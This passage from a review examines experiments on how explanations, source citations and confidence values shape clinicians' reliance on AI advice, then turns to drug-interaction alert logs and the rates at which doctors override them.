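| Basic | 7 | 9 | 18.6 minutes |
| Full | 9 | 11 | 7.8 minutes |
| Delayed | 10 | 11 | 9.8 minutes |

The full version was much faster than the basic one, but the two differed in too many ways to tell what the graph or the reasoning contributed. An automated history alone could have saved much of the time.

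Physicians who used the full version also rated their trust in each of its diagnoses from 0 to 100. Their trust averaged 81 for the 17 diagnoses that experts judged correct and 30 for the 19 judged incorrect. Physicians had a strong hint from the bars, because the system's own likelihood averaged 67 for the correct diagnoses and 36 for the incorrect ones. Their ratings separated the two groups more sharply, which suggests that they also used their own judgement. The paths may have helped with this, but nobody rated the same diagnoses without them.

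In one case, a patient had lung scarring caused by nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic she had taken every night for a long time but couldn't remember the name of. DIAGLINK proposed three other causes, and the physician submitted the same three. Zhou and colleagues consider the outcome acceptable because the system also recommended a scan and a check of the antibiotic's name, which together would lead to the right diagnosis. But a physician who relied too heavily on the system would have given the same answer.

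The researchers tested for this kind of anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see, by comparing the full version with the delayed one. They found no significant difference (p = 1.00) and concluded that the system had no noticeable anchoring effect. But the comparison was too small to rule one out. With 12 cases, the test could detect a difference only if the two versions led to different results in at least six, all in the same direction.

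### Moving towards correct advice

Some experiments measure how far people move towards advice rather than whether their final answer is right. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) asked 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors, to estimate a patient's chance of having a heart attack in the near future. Each participant read a patient's past diagnoses, made an estimate from 0 to 100%, saw the software's advice and made a second estimate. They did this for two similar patients, once with the advice alone and once with the advice and an explanation.

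The advice came from a neural network, so the explanation was post-hoc. Like a graph path, though, the method drew on medical knowledge, using it to select the diagnoses to highlight. The screen coloured the past diagnoses that had most influenced the prediction. It also showed diagnoses absent from the patient's history that would have changed the prediction if present, and summarised both groups in a few lines of text.

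The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it (p = 0.002). At a weight of 0.31, a participant who first estimated 40% and received advice of 100% would move to about 59%. Stated trust, confidence and intention to use the system did not change significantly. Many participants were dissatisfied with the explanation. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found too much on the screen to interpret. The explanation therefore influenced people who were dissatisfied with it, and a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected that influence.

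But the advice always predicted a heart attack, and it was always right. Anyone who moved their estimate towards it became more accurate, so an explanation that merely made people more compliant would have produced the same result. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and propose testing wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, because it also used only cases in which the advice was correct.

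### A clinical explanation added to SHAP

SHAP scores how much each input raised or lowered a model's output. A clinician may see from these scores that a low blood count contributed most to a recommendation without learning why it matters for this patient. Rule-based systems can supply a written explanation of why it matters from a template, so it is useful to know whether such an explanation affects decisions more than the scores alone.

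*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three displays of advice with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of prescribing blood products before operations. One display gave only the result, another added SHAP scores, and the third added both SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. For each display, participants worked through six written cases, making a decision before and after seeing the advice. The researchers varied the order of the displays.

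| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, senior faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability, all participants (of 100) | 60 | 69 | 73 |

Faculty gave the least weight to advice shown without an explanation, and the weight they gave it changed the most when explanations were added. Among fellows, who already gave unexplained advice a good deal of weight, the differences were not statistically significant. The effect also seemed to vary by specialty. In emergency departments, the weight rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with the full explanation, while in surgical departments it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be due to chance. Trust scores also rose with each added level of explanation, from 25.7 to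 28.8 to 31.0 among residents.

These large effects suggest that clinicians respond better to medical reasons than to a chart of scores. However, the third display contained everything in the second, so its advantage might come from the added information as well as the wording. The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. Agreement rose, but these outcomes don't show whether the clinicians rejected more wrong suggestions, like the doctors at Hospital A, or accepted more of them, like those at Hospital C.

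If clinical explanations are the most persuasive kind, designers also have a strong incentive to add them whether or not they are faithful.

### A biased model that showed its bias

By far the largest of these experiments deliberately included some bad advice. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways).

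Participants first assessed two patients without help, with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with predictions from an image-reading model, three from a standard version and three from a version with a systematic bias. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw explanations that marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
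|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points with the biased model, much more than they gained with the standard one. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The experiment does not exclude a useful effect, but it makes a full recovery very unlikely, since even the top of that range is well below 11.3 points.

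The clinicians could in principle have noticed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that bone density is no reason to diagnose pneumonia, but they may not have understood what the highlighted area meant, or may not have thought to question it. In the warfarin case, a trace would print "warfarin entry copied from February 2024", which needs less interpretation than a coloured patch on a rib. This experiment cannot show whether doctors would act on such a trace.

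Estimated accuracy was slightly higher with explanations than without them for both models. If explanations always made bad advice more persuasive, they should have lowered accuracy further with the biased model.

### Following half-right predictions

In a thesis by Orlowska on software that predicted whether COVID-19 patients should go home or stay in hospital, clinicians accepted errors much more often. The explanations they saw were SHAP scores, a decision tree, and a Bayesian network (a readable diagram of probabilities). The tree and the network are closer to rules than most of the explanations in these experiments, since a person can follow their steps.

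The clinicians complied with 86% of the software's predictions, although only half were correct. They therefore followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions, because even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions in every 100, they would also have accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, which appears to describe the same study, reports a small sample of 10 clinicians. The study compared kinds of explanation with one another, so it does not show whether clinicians would have followed fewer wrong suggestions with no explanation. It does show that readable reasons do not guarantee that people will reject bad advice.

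### Where intensive-care doctors looked

A clinician has to look at an explanation before it can help. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 19 intensive-care physicians wear glasses that recorded where they looked. Each physician treated a mannequin in six simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, they chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw advice on a large screen and could change their doses.

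The researchers made up the advice. In four cases it was safe, and in two it was a dangerous overdose or underdose. Four explanations appeared beside it each time:

- a description of how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives;
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying;
- the five inputs that had mattered most;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

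Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, and the experiment was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Physicians rejected unsafe advice more often, but the eye-tracking data doesn't clearly show that the explanations were the reason.

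The study's design made it hard for the explanations to help. Each case had the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so nothing in them was specific to the error. Every physician also saw explanations in every case, so the study could not compare explained advice with advice alone. A fairer test would use explanations that change with the advice, as a rule trace does.

After the experiment, the physicians rated the explanations as fairly useful overall, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. Designers who choose an explanation because clinicians rate it useful may therefore choose one that clinicians seldom read.

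*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a related simulation study, also found that physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one. Their attention to the explanations again did not differ between the two. Unsafe recommendations made physicians more likely to refer the decision to someone else, and juniors did this more than seniors. Referral may be a more realistic safeguard than expecting a junior doctor to find the fault alone. In a minority of cases, however, a colleague's intervention swayed the physician towards the unsafe recommendation.

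### A readable model for ultrasound images

The explanations that Jabbour and colleagues tested showed which areas of an image influenced a model, but not how the model used them. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model whose explanations are part of its calculation. The model estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images. A screen can show, for example, that a region resembles one from a 30-week fetus. The researchers simplified the model so that four such comparisons made up 80% of its calculation on average. This design is close to what Rudin recommends.

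Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 fetal head images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked without the model in the first stage, saw its estimates in the second, and saw both its estimates and explanations in the third.

| | Alone | With estimates | With estimates and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
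| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The estimates brought a large improvement. The further changes when explanations were added were all too small to distinguish from chance, and practice could account for some of them because the explanations always came last. Trust did not change significantly either, and the answers leaned slightly towards distrust.

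Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if a participant moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the true age than their own first estimate, and not when it is further away. This definition doesn't require deciding how close an estimate must be to count as right. Suppose the true age is 200 days and a participant first estimates 180. If the model estimates 195, moving to 185 is appropriate. If the model estimates 150, the participant should stay at 180 or move away from the model's estimate. By this measure, about three in ten responses were still inappropriate after participants saw explanations.

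The effect of explanations varied widely between people. Explanations cut the error of two participants by 7.1 days each, but four of the ten did worse with them, two by more than four days. Those who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve. The researchers found no factor knowable beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions of AI, that predicted who would benefit, but with ten participants they could have detected only a very strong relationship.

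Participants' comments suggest some reasons for this. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring parts of the fetus, but to use the explanations they had to judge whether two patches of an image looked alike. One participant could not see why the examples came from fetuses of completely different ages. Another lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its predictions. A third wrote that proof of the model's accuracy was all the explanation they needed, which is close to London's position.

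That participant's view was reasonable for this task. The model's average error was 9.4 days, and even with explanations, the group would have done better on average by copying the model every time. As with the dermatologists in the earlier study, the main problem was that people adjusted their answers too little towards advice that was usually better than their own judgement.

### Comparing the effects

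The table shows what explanations added in each of the main experiments. Where an experiment did not score right and wrong advice separately, the table gives a single result for both.

| Study | Trust | Accuracy when advice was right | Accuracy when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (graph paths) | Higher | Up 46%, right and wrong combined | No separate score |
| Zhou and colleagues (graph and written reasoning) | 81 for right diagnoses, 30 for wrong; no comparison without explanations | Effect of explanations not isolated | Effect of explanations not isolated |
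| Panigutti and colleagues (highlighted diagnoses) | No significant change | Estimates moved closer to the right answer | No wrong advice |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | Higher | Not an outcome; weight of advice rose | Not an outcome |
| Jabbour and colleagues (marked X-rays) | Not a main outcome | 1.5 points higher with the standard model | 2.3 points higher with the biased model, not significant |
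| Nagendran and colleagues (four explanations at once) | Not measured | No comparison without explanations | No comparison without explanations |
| Nicolson and colleagues (image comparisons) | No significant change | Error 1.4 days lower, right and wrong combined, not significant | No separate score |

The effect of explanations on trust varies. A plain clinical explanation raised trust in the blood-product study, but unfamiliar image comparisons did not in the ultrasound study. This agrees with a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises the review as finding that explanations can raise trust when they are clear, concise and clinically relevant, but can have no effect or lower it when they are confusing or fit the task poorly.

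The measured effect of explanations on accuracy depends largely on what the researchers compared. When they first gave people the advice alone and then added reasons, as in the ultrasound study, the advice accounted for most of the improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, then to 88.5% with explanations, but the second increase was not significant. An experiment that compares a full system with no system, or with a much simpler one, would make the whole improvement look like an effect of the explanations.

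The clearest benefits come from studies that measured whether clinicians moved towards the advice. That is a fair measure of whether explanations persuade people, and they often do. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. If clinicians respond in the same way, part of the gain in the heart-attack and blood-product studies came from giving any explanation at all, regardless of its content.

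TxGNN is the exception, since its researchers measured accuracy against a display that also contained the predictions. The effect may be larger because of what the paths contain. A specialist who has never considered a drug for a rare disease may learn from a path that the drug acts on a relevant gene, and can compare that with what she knows. A mark on an X-ray gives her no such fact, since she can already see that part of the image. Participants also spent longer on each decision when they had paths, which suggests that they were thinking about the paths. However, the study was one of the smallest, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

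*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software that grades how far a cancer has spread, found that clinicians' ability to detect errors varied with the type of explanation. One type let radiologists check individual tumours on the scan for errors, but not the logic used to assign a stage from them.

Rule traces may expose errors in a patient's data better than the explanations in these experiments, though not errors in the rule itself. Testing this would require cases with planted data errors, such as a record that lists a drug the patient no longer takes. Researchers could then compare clinicians' reliance on correct advice and their self-reliance with and without the trace.

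## Experiments with citations and confidence values

A citation gives a clinician something to check outside the software, and a confidence value can help her decide how much checking a suggestion needs. But she may also accept advice without checking it because a guideline is listed beside it or the screen shows "95%". Researchers have to include some wrong advice in their experiments to tell whether citations and confidence values help clinicians judge advice or only make it more convincing.

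### Why clinicians might prefer literature

To learn how doctors check one another's suggestions, Qian Yang and her colleagues at Cornell University interviewed nine doctors from various specialties and three clinical librarians, Newswise reports. They learned that doctors who disagree about a patient look up relevant studies, then consider how good each study is and how closely it fits the case. *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023) describes a prototype that imitates this process. It shows the patient's history and test results on one side of the screen and the AI's suggestion on the other, followed by relevant studies. GPT-3, an early language model, finds the studies and writes a short summary of each.

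Hou, Yang and colleagues had already argued that medical literature might suit clinicians better than an explanation of how a model works. Doctors sometimes distrust a prediction even when they fully understand how the model made it, because medicine's ranking of evidence, which puts randomised trials near the top, has no place for a model's inference. A doctor who uses several models would also have to learn a different kind of explanation for each, whereas she already knows how to read a trial.

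The doctors who saw the prototype found the studies easy to understand and preferred them to an explanation of the AI's inner workings. But the design was meant to help doctors accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones, and interviews cannot measure whether it does. The summaries also add a risk, because a doctor who reads only GPT-3's summary of a study is checking one model's output against another's.

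Later studies also found that clinicians like to see sources. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that includes references and previews of the source text in its answers. UroBot scored 84% for source verifiability, compared with 35% for ChatGPT, and the urologists trusted UroBot more. However, UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often (73% compared with 50%), so the urologists may have trusted it more because its answers were better.

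*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools such as literature search. One case was a woman with poorly controlled asthma and a very fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it searched the guidelines, found that adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician could see the search and look up the guideline.

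Three physicians reviewed 315 such cases without knowing which system wrote which text. They preferred the reasoning with visible tool use in 84% of cases, but ranked the answers from o3 with tools first for adoption in only 49%, compared with 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for the older GPT-4o. For diagnoses and laboratory tests, the difference between the two versions of o3 was not statistically significant.

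The physicians sometimes ranked a wrong answer first, which Yan and colleagues count as over-reliance. That measure counts too many cases, because the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong. It also misses some cases, since a physician might be willing to adopt a wrong answer she ranked second.

### Citations beside right and wrong answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured decisions instead of preferences. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and searches again if not. It then passes the ten best passages to a language model, which answers the question and lists the passages it used.

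Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. The researchers told them to rate the support regardless of whether they thought CORA was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Reliance on correct advice was 64% (110 of 171 decisions) and self-reliance was 65% (31 of 48). These averages conceal a large difference between answers that seemed well supported and answers that did not:

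| Physician's view of the citations | Corrected a wrong answer when CORA was right | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When a citation seemed to support the suggestion, physicians gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. When no citation seemed to support it, they nearly always kept a right answer but also missed most chances to correct a wrong one.

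The first pattern is defensible. The table's first row covers 144 disagreements in which either CORA or the physician was right, and CORA was right in 121 of them (84%), so a physician who switched whenever she saw a supportive citation would have done well. In the second row, physicians were too cautious. They changed their answer in only 19 of those 75 disagreements, although CORA was right in 50. Apparent support was a useful clue to whether CORA was right, but physicians had little success in spotting the exceptions.

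The figures on wrong advice are imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. In 23 of these, the advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, and physicians resisted the advice 35% of the time (95% confidence interval, 17% to 53%). For the other 25 decisions, the interval was 79% to 100%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The cause of the gap is less certain because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously and rated its support higher as a result. The wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have come from questions on which physicians were less sure of themselves.

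The experiment also does not show how much of the rise in accuracy came from the citations. No physician saw CORA's answers without them, and some physicians might have corrected a mistake just by looking at the question again. CORA was wrong in only 92 of the 736 decisions, so copying its answer every time would have given an accuracy of 87.5%, higher than the physicians achieved with its help.

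Citations could be more or less influential in a hospital than they were in this experiment. The researchers required a rating for every passage and highlighted the relevant sentences, so these physicians probably read the sources more closely than a busy doctor would. They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook. If clinicians could see them, a respected name might make a citation more influential even when the passage doesn't support the advice.

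### Whether people open the sources

Outside an experiment like this one, clinicians don't have to read what they are shown. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who received a language model's answers with links opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time. Yet answers with sources were associated with less over-reliance. The earlier researchers had chosen sources containing high-quality, correct information, and Warren and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from their contents. If the sources were poor, people who didn't open the links would not have this protection.

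In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues made checking much easier by giving participants two documents with each AI verdict, which they could open on the same screen. The participants, 208 online workers, assessed the AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, while the rest saw the verdict and a certainty score without an explanation. Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Participants tended to use the explanations if they trusted the AI more and the documents if they trusted it less.

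The task affects how people divide their attention between the AI and the documents. In a pilot for this experiment, researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and several concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a five-minute limit. People seem willing to read sources that are close at hand and likely to settle the question. A doctor has less reason to open the Ontario study, which is long and will not tell her whether this patient still takes warfarin. She might read the two relevant lines of the decision table if the card displayed them.

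Chanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. The contents of a random citation aren't a good reason to trust an answer, so the presence of a citation must have had its own effect. However, the participants were not experts, and a rise in stated trust does not show that they would have acted on the answers.

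### Five ways of stating an AI's performance

A confidence value gives the clinician no source passage to read, so she can only compare it with what she knows of the case or learn from experience how often such values are right.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of describing an AI's performance. The 272 participants were American adults recruited online, not clinicians. They used facts such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus, and the AI was right in 32 of those 40. One group worked without the AI, and the other four saw its predictions with different amounts of information about its reliability.

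| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, and the AI's accuracy for similar people as well as overall | 81.5% |

To produce the figure for similar people, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first would be wrong. The tree sorts people into groups with shared characteristics, and the screen shows the AI's accuracy for the person's group, such as 82.5%. A hospital could similarly report how often pharmacists had agreed with Rule 12's advice for patients over 65 with poor kidney function.

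Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Participants who were told the AI's overall accuracy were more likely to follow it than those who saw only its predictions, but their scores were not measurably better, presumably because the figure was the same for every case. The group that saw confidence values scored slightly higher than the AI's 80%, so people and AI together can do a little better than either alone.

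Behzad and colleagues selected the AI's eight errors so that four had suitably low confidence values and four had misleadingly high ones. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, both groups that saw case-specific values followed fewer of the errors with low values but more of those with high values. A participant who trusted every high value would have got four cases wrong and could have scored at most 90%.

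*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which shares several authors with the original study, applies these results to physicians. It describes showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. The original results don't support this. People shown this accuracy figure followed confident errors slightly less often than people shown confidence values, but the difference was not significant, and both groups followed them more often than people shown no figure.

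The results may also not carry over to medicine because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Over 50 decisions, including practice, they could learn how far to trust a high or low confidence value. A doctor who switches an antibiotic because of a 90% confidence value may never learn whether the switch was necessary.

### Reliability information for clinicians

A confidence value for each case could still be valuable in medicine, because people and software often make mistakes on different cases. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) gives an example from skin cancer. The AI classified 12 of 15 cases correctly, while participants working alone were right only 53% of the time. But more than half the participants correctly classified two of the three cases that the AI got wrong. Real confidence values never identify errors perfectly, but if the AI had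 marked only those three cases as uncertain, and participants had used their own judgement on them and copied the AI on the other 12, they would have averaged more than 13 out of 15.

DIAGLINK, the graph-based system described earlier, did show physicians a likelihood for each diagnosis. These likelihoods were generally much higher for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about how physicians respond to an incorrect diagnosis shown with a high likelihood.

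Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, studied a related situation, in which a prediction for one patient conflicts with a clinical trial. They showed 32 physicians 12 versions of a case about a 62-year-old man with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians chose between two treatments, called red and blue. An invented trial always favoured red, but in half the versions an invented model predicted that red would give the patient no survival benefit. Physicians saw the trial first, then the model's predictions, then information about how the model had been trained and validated. They could change their choice at each stage.

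When the trial and the model disagreed, most physicians moved towards the treatment the model favoured, often before they had seen any information about the model's quality. That information then raised their ratings of the model's reliability, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about. This clearly suggests that the information reassured them even though they had not examined it closely.

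It is harder to say whether the physicians relied on the model too much. The researchers call the shift a tendency towards automation bias, but the data were invented, so neither treatment could be called correct. In eight of the 12 versions, the man was too ill to have qualified for the trial, so a physician could reasonably look for evidence closer to his case. In four of those eight, though, the model had not been trained on data from any similar patients either, so a physician who checked would have found little reason to prefer it.

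### Telling a check from a signal of authority

A clinician who checks a citation should base her decision on what the source contains, whereas one who treats it as a sign of authority needs only to see that it is there. Relying on a citation's presence is understandable, because reading takes time and most citations from a good system accompany good advice. In the CORA experiment, a doctor who switched to the system's suggestion whenever a citation looked supportive would have been right in about five out of six disagreements. This habit fails only in the uncommon cases where the doctor was right and the system wrong, which are the cases where her review is supposed to protect the patient.

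Even a doctor who does check may miss an error. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Ashoo (2026) considers it easy to confirm that a source contains the claimed information, but slow to confirm that the AI has interpreted it correctly. He doubts that anyone has time to check that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. A doctor who skips that last check could read the decision table behind the warfarin advice and still not notice that the woman no longer takes the drug.

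This is also a reason to question Chanda and colleagues' claim that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. The claim may hold for exam questions, which contain all the facts. But in clinical practice, a sound guideline can support advice that is wrong because the patient's record is out of date.

To separate checking from deference, Chanda and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the advice and the quality of the citation independently. Physicians would see right and wrong advice, each with no citation, with one that supports it, with one that is merely on the same topic, or with one that contradicts it. The two explanations predict different results when the advice is wrong:

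| Citation beside wrong advice | If physicians check it | If it acts as a signal of authority |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some accept the advice | Some accept the advice |
| Same topic, no support | About as many accept it | More accept it |
| Contradicts the advice | Fewer accept it | More accept it |

Recording which physicians opened the source would help interpret the results but could not replace random assignment, because physicians who open sources may be more careful in general or may open them only when they already have doubts. Showing the guideline's name to only half the physicians would measure how much the name alone influences them.

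Such an experiment needs many more wrong suggestions than CORA produced. If half of CORA's answers had been wrong, and physicians had started with the right answer as often as they did on its actual errors, the same 46 people would have made about 190 decisions, instead of 48, that tested whether they kept a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. But physicians who notice so many errors will become more suspicious than they would be of a system that is usually right.

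Confidence values need a different test, since there is no text to vary. Showing the same advice with "60%" to some physicians and "95%" to others would not reveal a mistake, because physicians who could not know the number was arbitrary would have good reason to respond more strongly to 95%. A better experiment would run over many cases. One group would see well-calibrated values, the other would see the same values shuffled among the cases, and both would learn the correct answer after each case. Physicians who checked the numbers against the results would gradually stop following the shuffled ones. On a ward, where results arrive late or not at all, a doctor could follow shuffled numbers for years without noticing, so the hospital would have to check their calibration.

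## Alert records and trials in clinical practice

Clinicians in an experiment have little to do except consider the advice, but at work a warfarin warning may appear in the middle of a busy clinic, and the doctor can dismiss it with one click. Hospitals log these warnings and dismissals, and a few researchers have run randomised trials in working hospitals and clinics. This evidence comes from the care of real patients, but most of it was gathered for purposes other than testing explanations.

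### What an alert log contains

When Rule 12 fires for the woman on warfarin, the hospital's software might store this:

```
time        4 May 2026, 10:42
alert       Rule 12, version 3 (sulfamethoxazole and warfarin)
severity    major
response    override
reason      Will monitor
```

Researchers usually count an alert as accepted if the doctor cancels the new order or stops the other drug, and as overridden if the doctor continues with both drugs. These categories are too crude for this patient. If no other antibiotic suits her, the suggested response in the decision table behind Rule 12 is to reduce the warfarin and check her INR more often, but a doctor who does this will be logged as having overridden the alert.

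The log may also miss what a doctor does after overriding an alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that the doctor may later stop one of the drugs or order an ECG because of the alert.

The reasons doctors enter when they override alerts are of limited help. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them, most often giving the reason "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) or a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If those reasons were true, doctors followed a recommendation in about three in five overrides. But these entries record only what doctors intended to do, and a doctor in a hurry may pick whichever reason is quickest to select.

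The override reasons clinicians can choose from also vary by hospital. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 different reasons at 10 American sites. One site offered three and another 100, and many included reasons unrelated to drug interactions.

Above all, the log in this example doesn't show whether the override was right. It also doesn't show whether the doctor read the explanation, unless the software records when she opens the detail on the card. The log has no entry for an interaction that the software failed to flag.

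### How often doctors override alerts

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval, 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in single studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. Neither average is a reliable guide to the rate at a particular hospital, because hospitals use different databases and choose different thresholds for interrupting a doctor.

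Alert fatigue, the usual explanation for high override rates, can't fully explain them. The idea is that doctors see so many unimportant warnings that they stop reading them. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where a doctor who wanted to override an alert had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily. The pharmacist explained in detail why the drugs should not go together, but doctors still overrode 65.3% of the alerts.

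Every override required this conversation, so the rate might have been higher without it. But the doctors who overrode these alerts did so after hearing the reasons from a person they could question, and a written explanation on a screen is unlikely to be more persuasive.

### Judging whether an override was right

Experts have to review patients' records to judge whether overrides are justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often, and considered 338 of the 496 appropriate (68.2%). The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as damage to the heart or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and the sample covered only the most frequent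 overriders, so the figure may not hold for other clinicians.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that the share of interaction overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Experts within a study agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), so they were applying their criteria consistently, but the alerts and the criteria differed from one study to the next.

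Clinicians can be right to override most alerts. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert was not relevant.

Suppose a doctor sees 110 alerts of this kind, 10 of which call for action. If she accepts those 10 and dismisses the rest, her override rate is 91%. A colleague who accepts 10 alerts at random will on average act on only about one of the 10 that matter, but the log will show the same override rate for both doctors.

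This complicates judging explanations by their effect on overrides. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts it examined were correct in content, but many were not relevant to the patient. A good explanation would help the doctor see quickly that such an alert doesn't apply. If the woman's card shows that her warfarin entry is a copy from 2024, and she confirms that she has stopped the drug, her doctor should override the warning, which would raise the override rate even though the explanation had worked.

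### Severity labels and hard stops

Severity labels are the only one of the four displays that many hospitals already attach to alerts, so alert logs contain more evidence about them than about the other three. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for interactions. One tiered its alerts, displaying them differently according to severity, and the other did not. The researchers analysed 71,350 alerts from a year of hospital care.

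| Alerts that doctors accepted | Hospital without tiers | Hospital with tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 34% | 100% |
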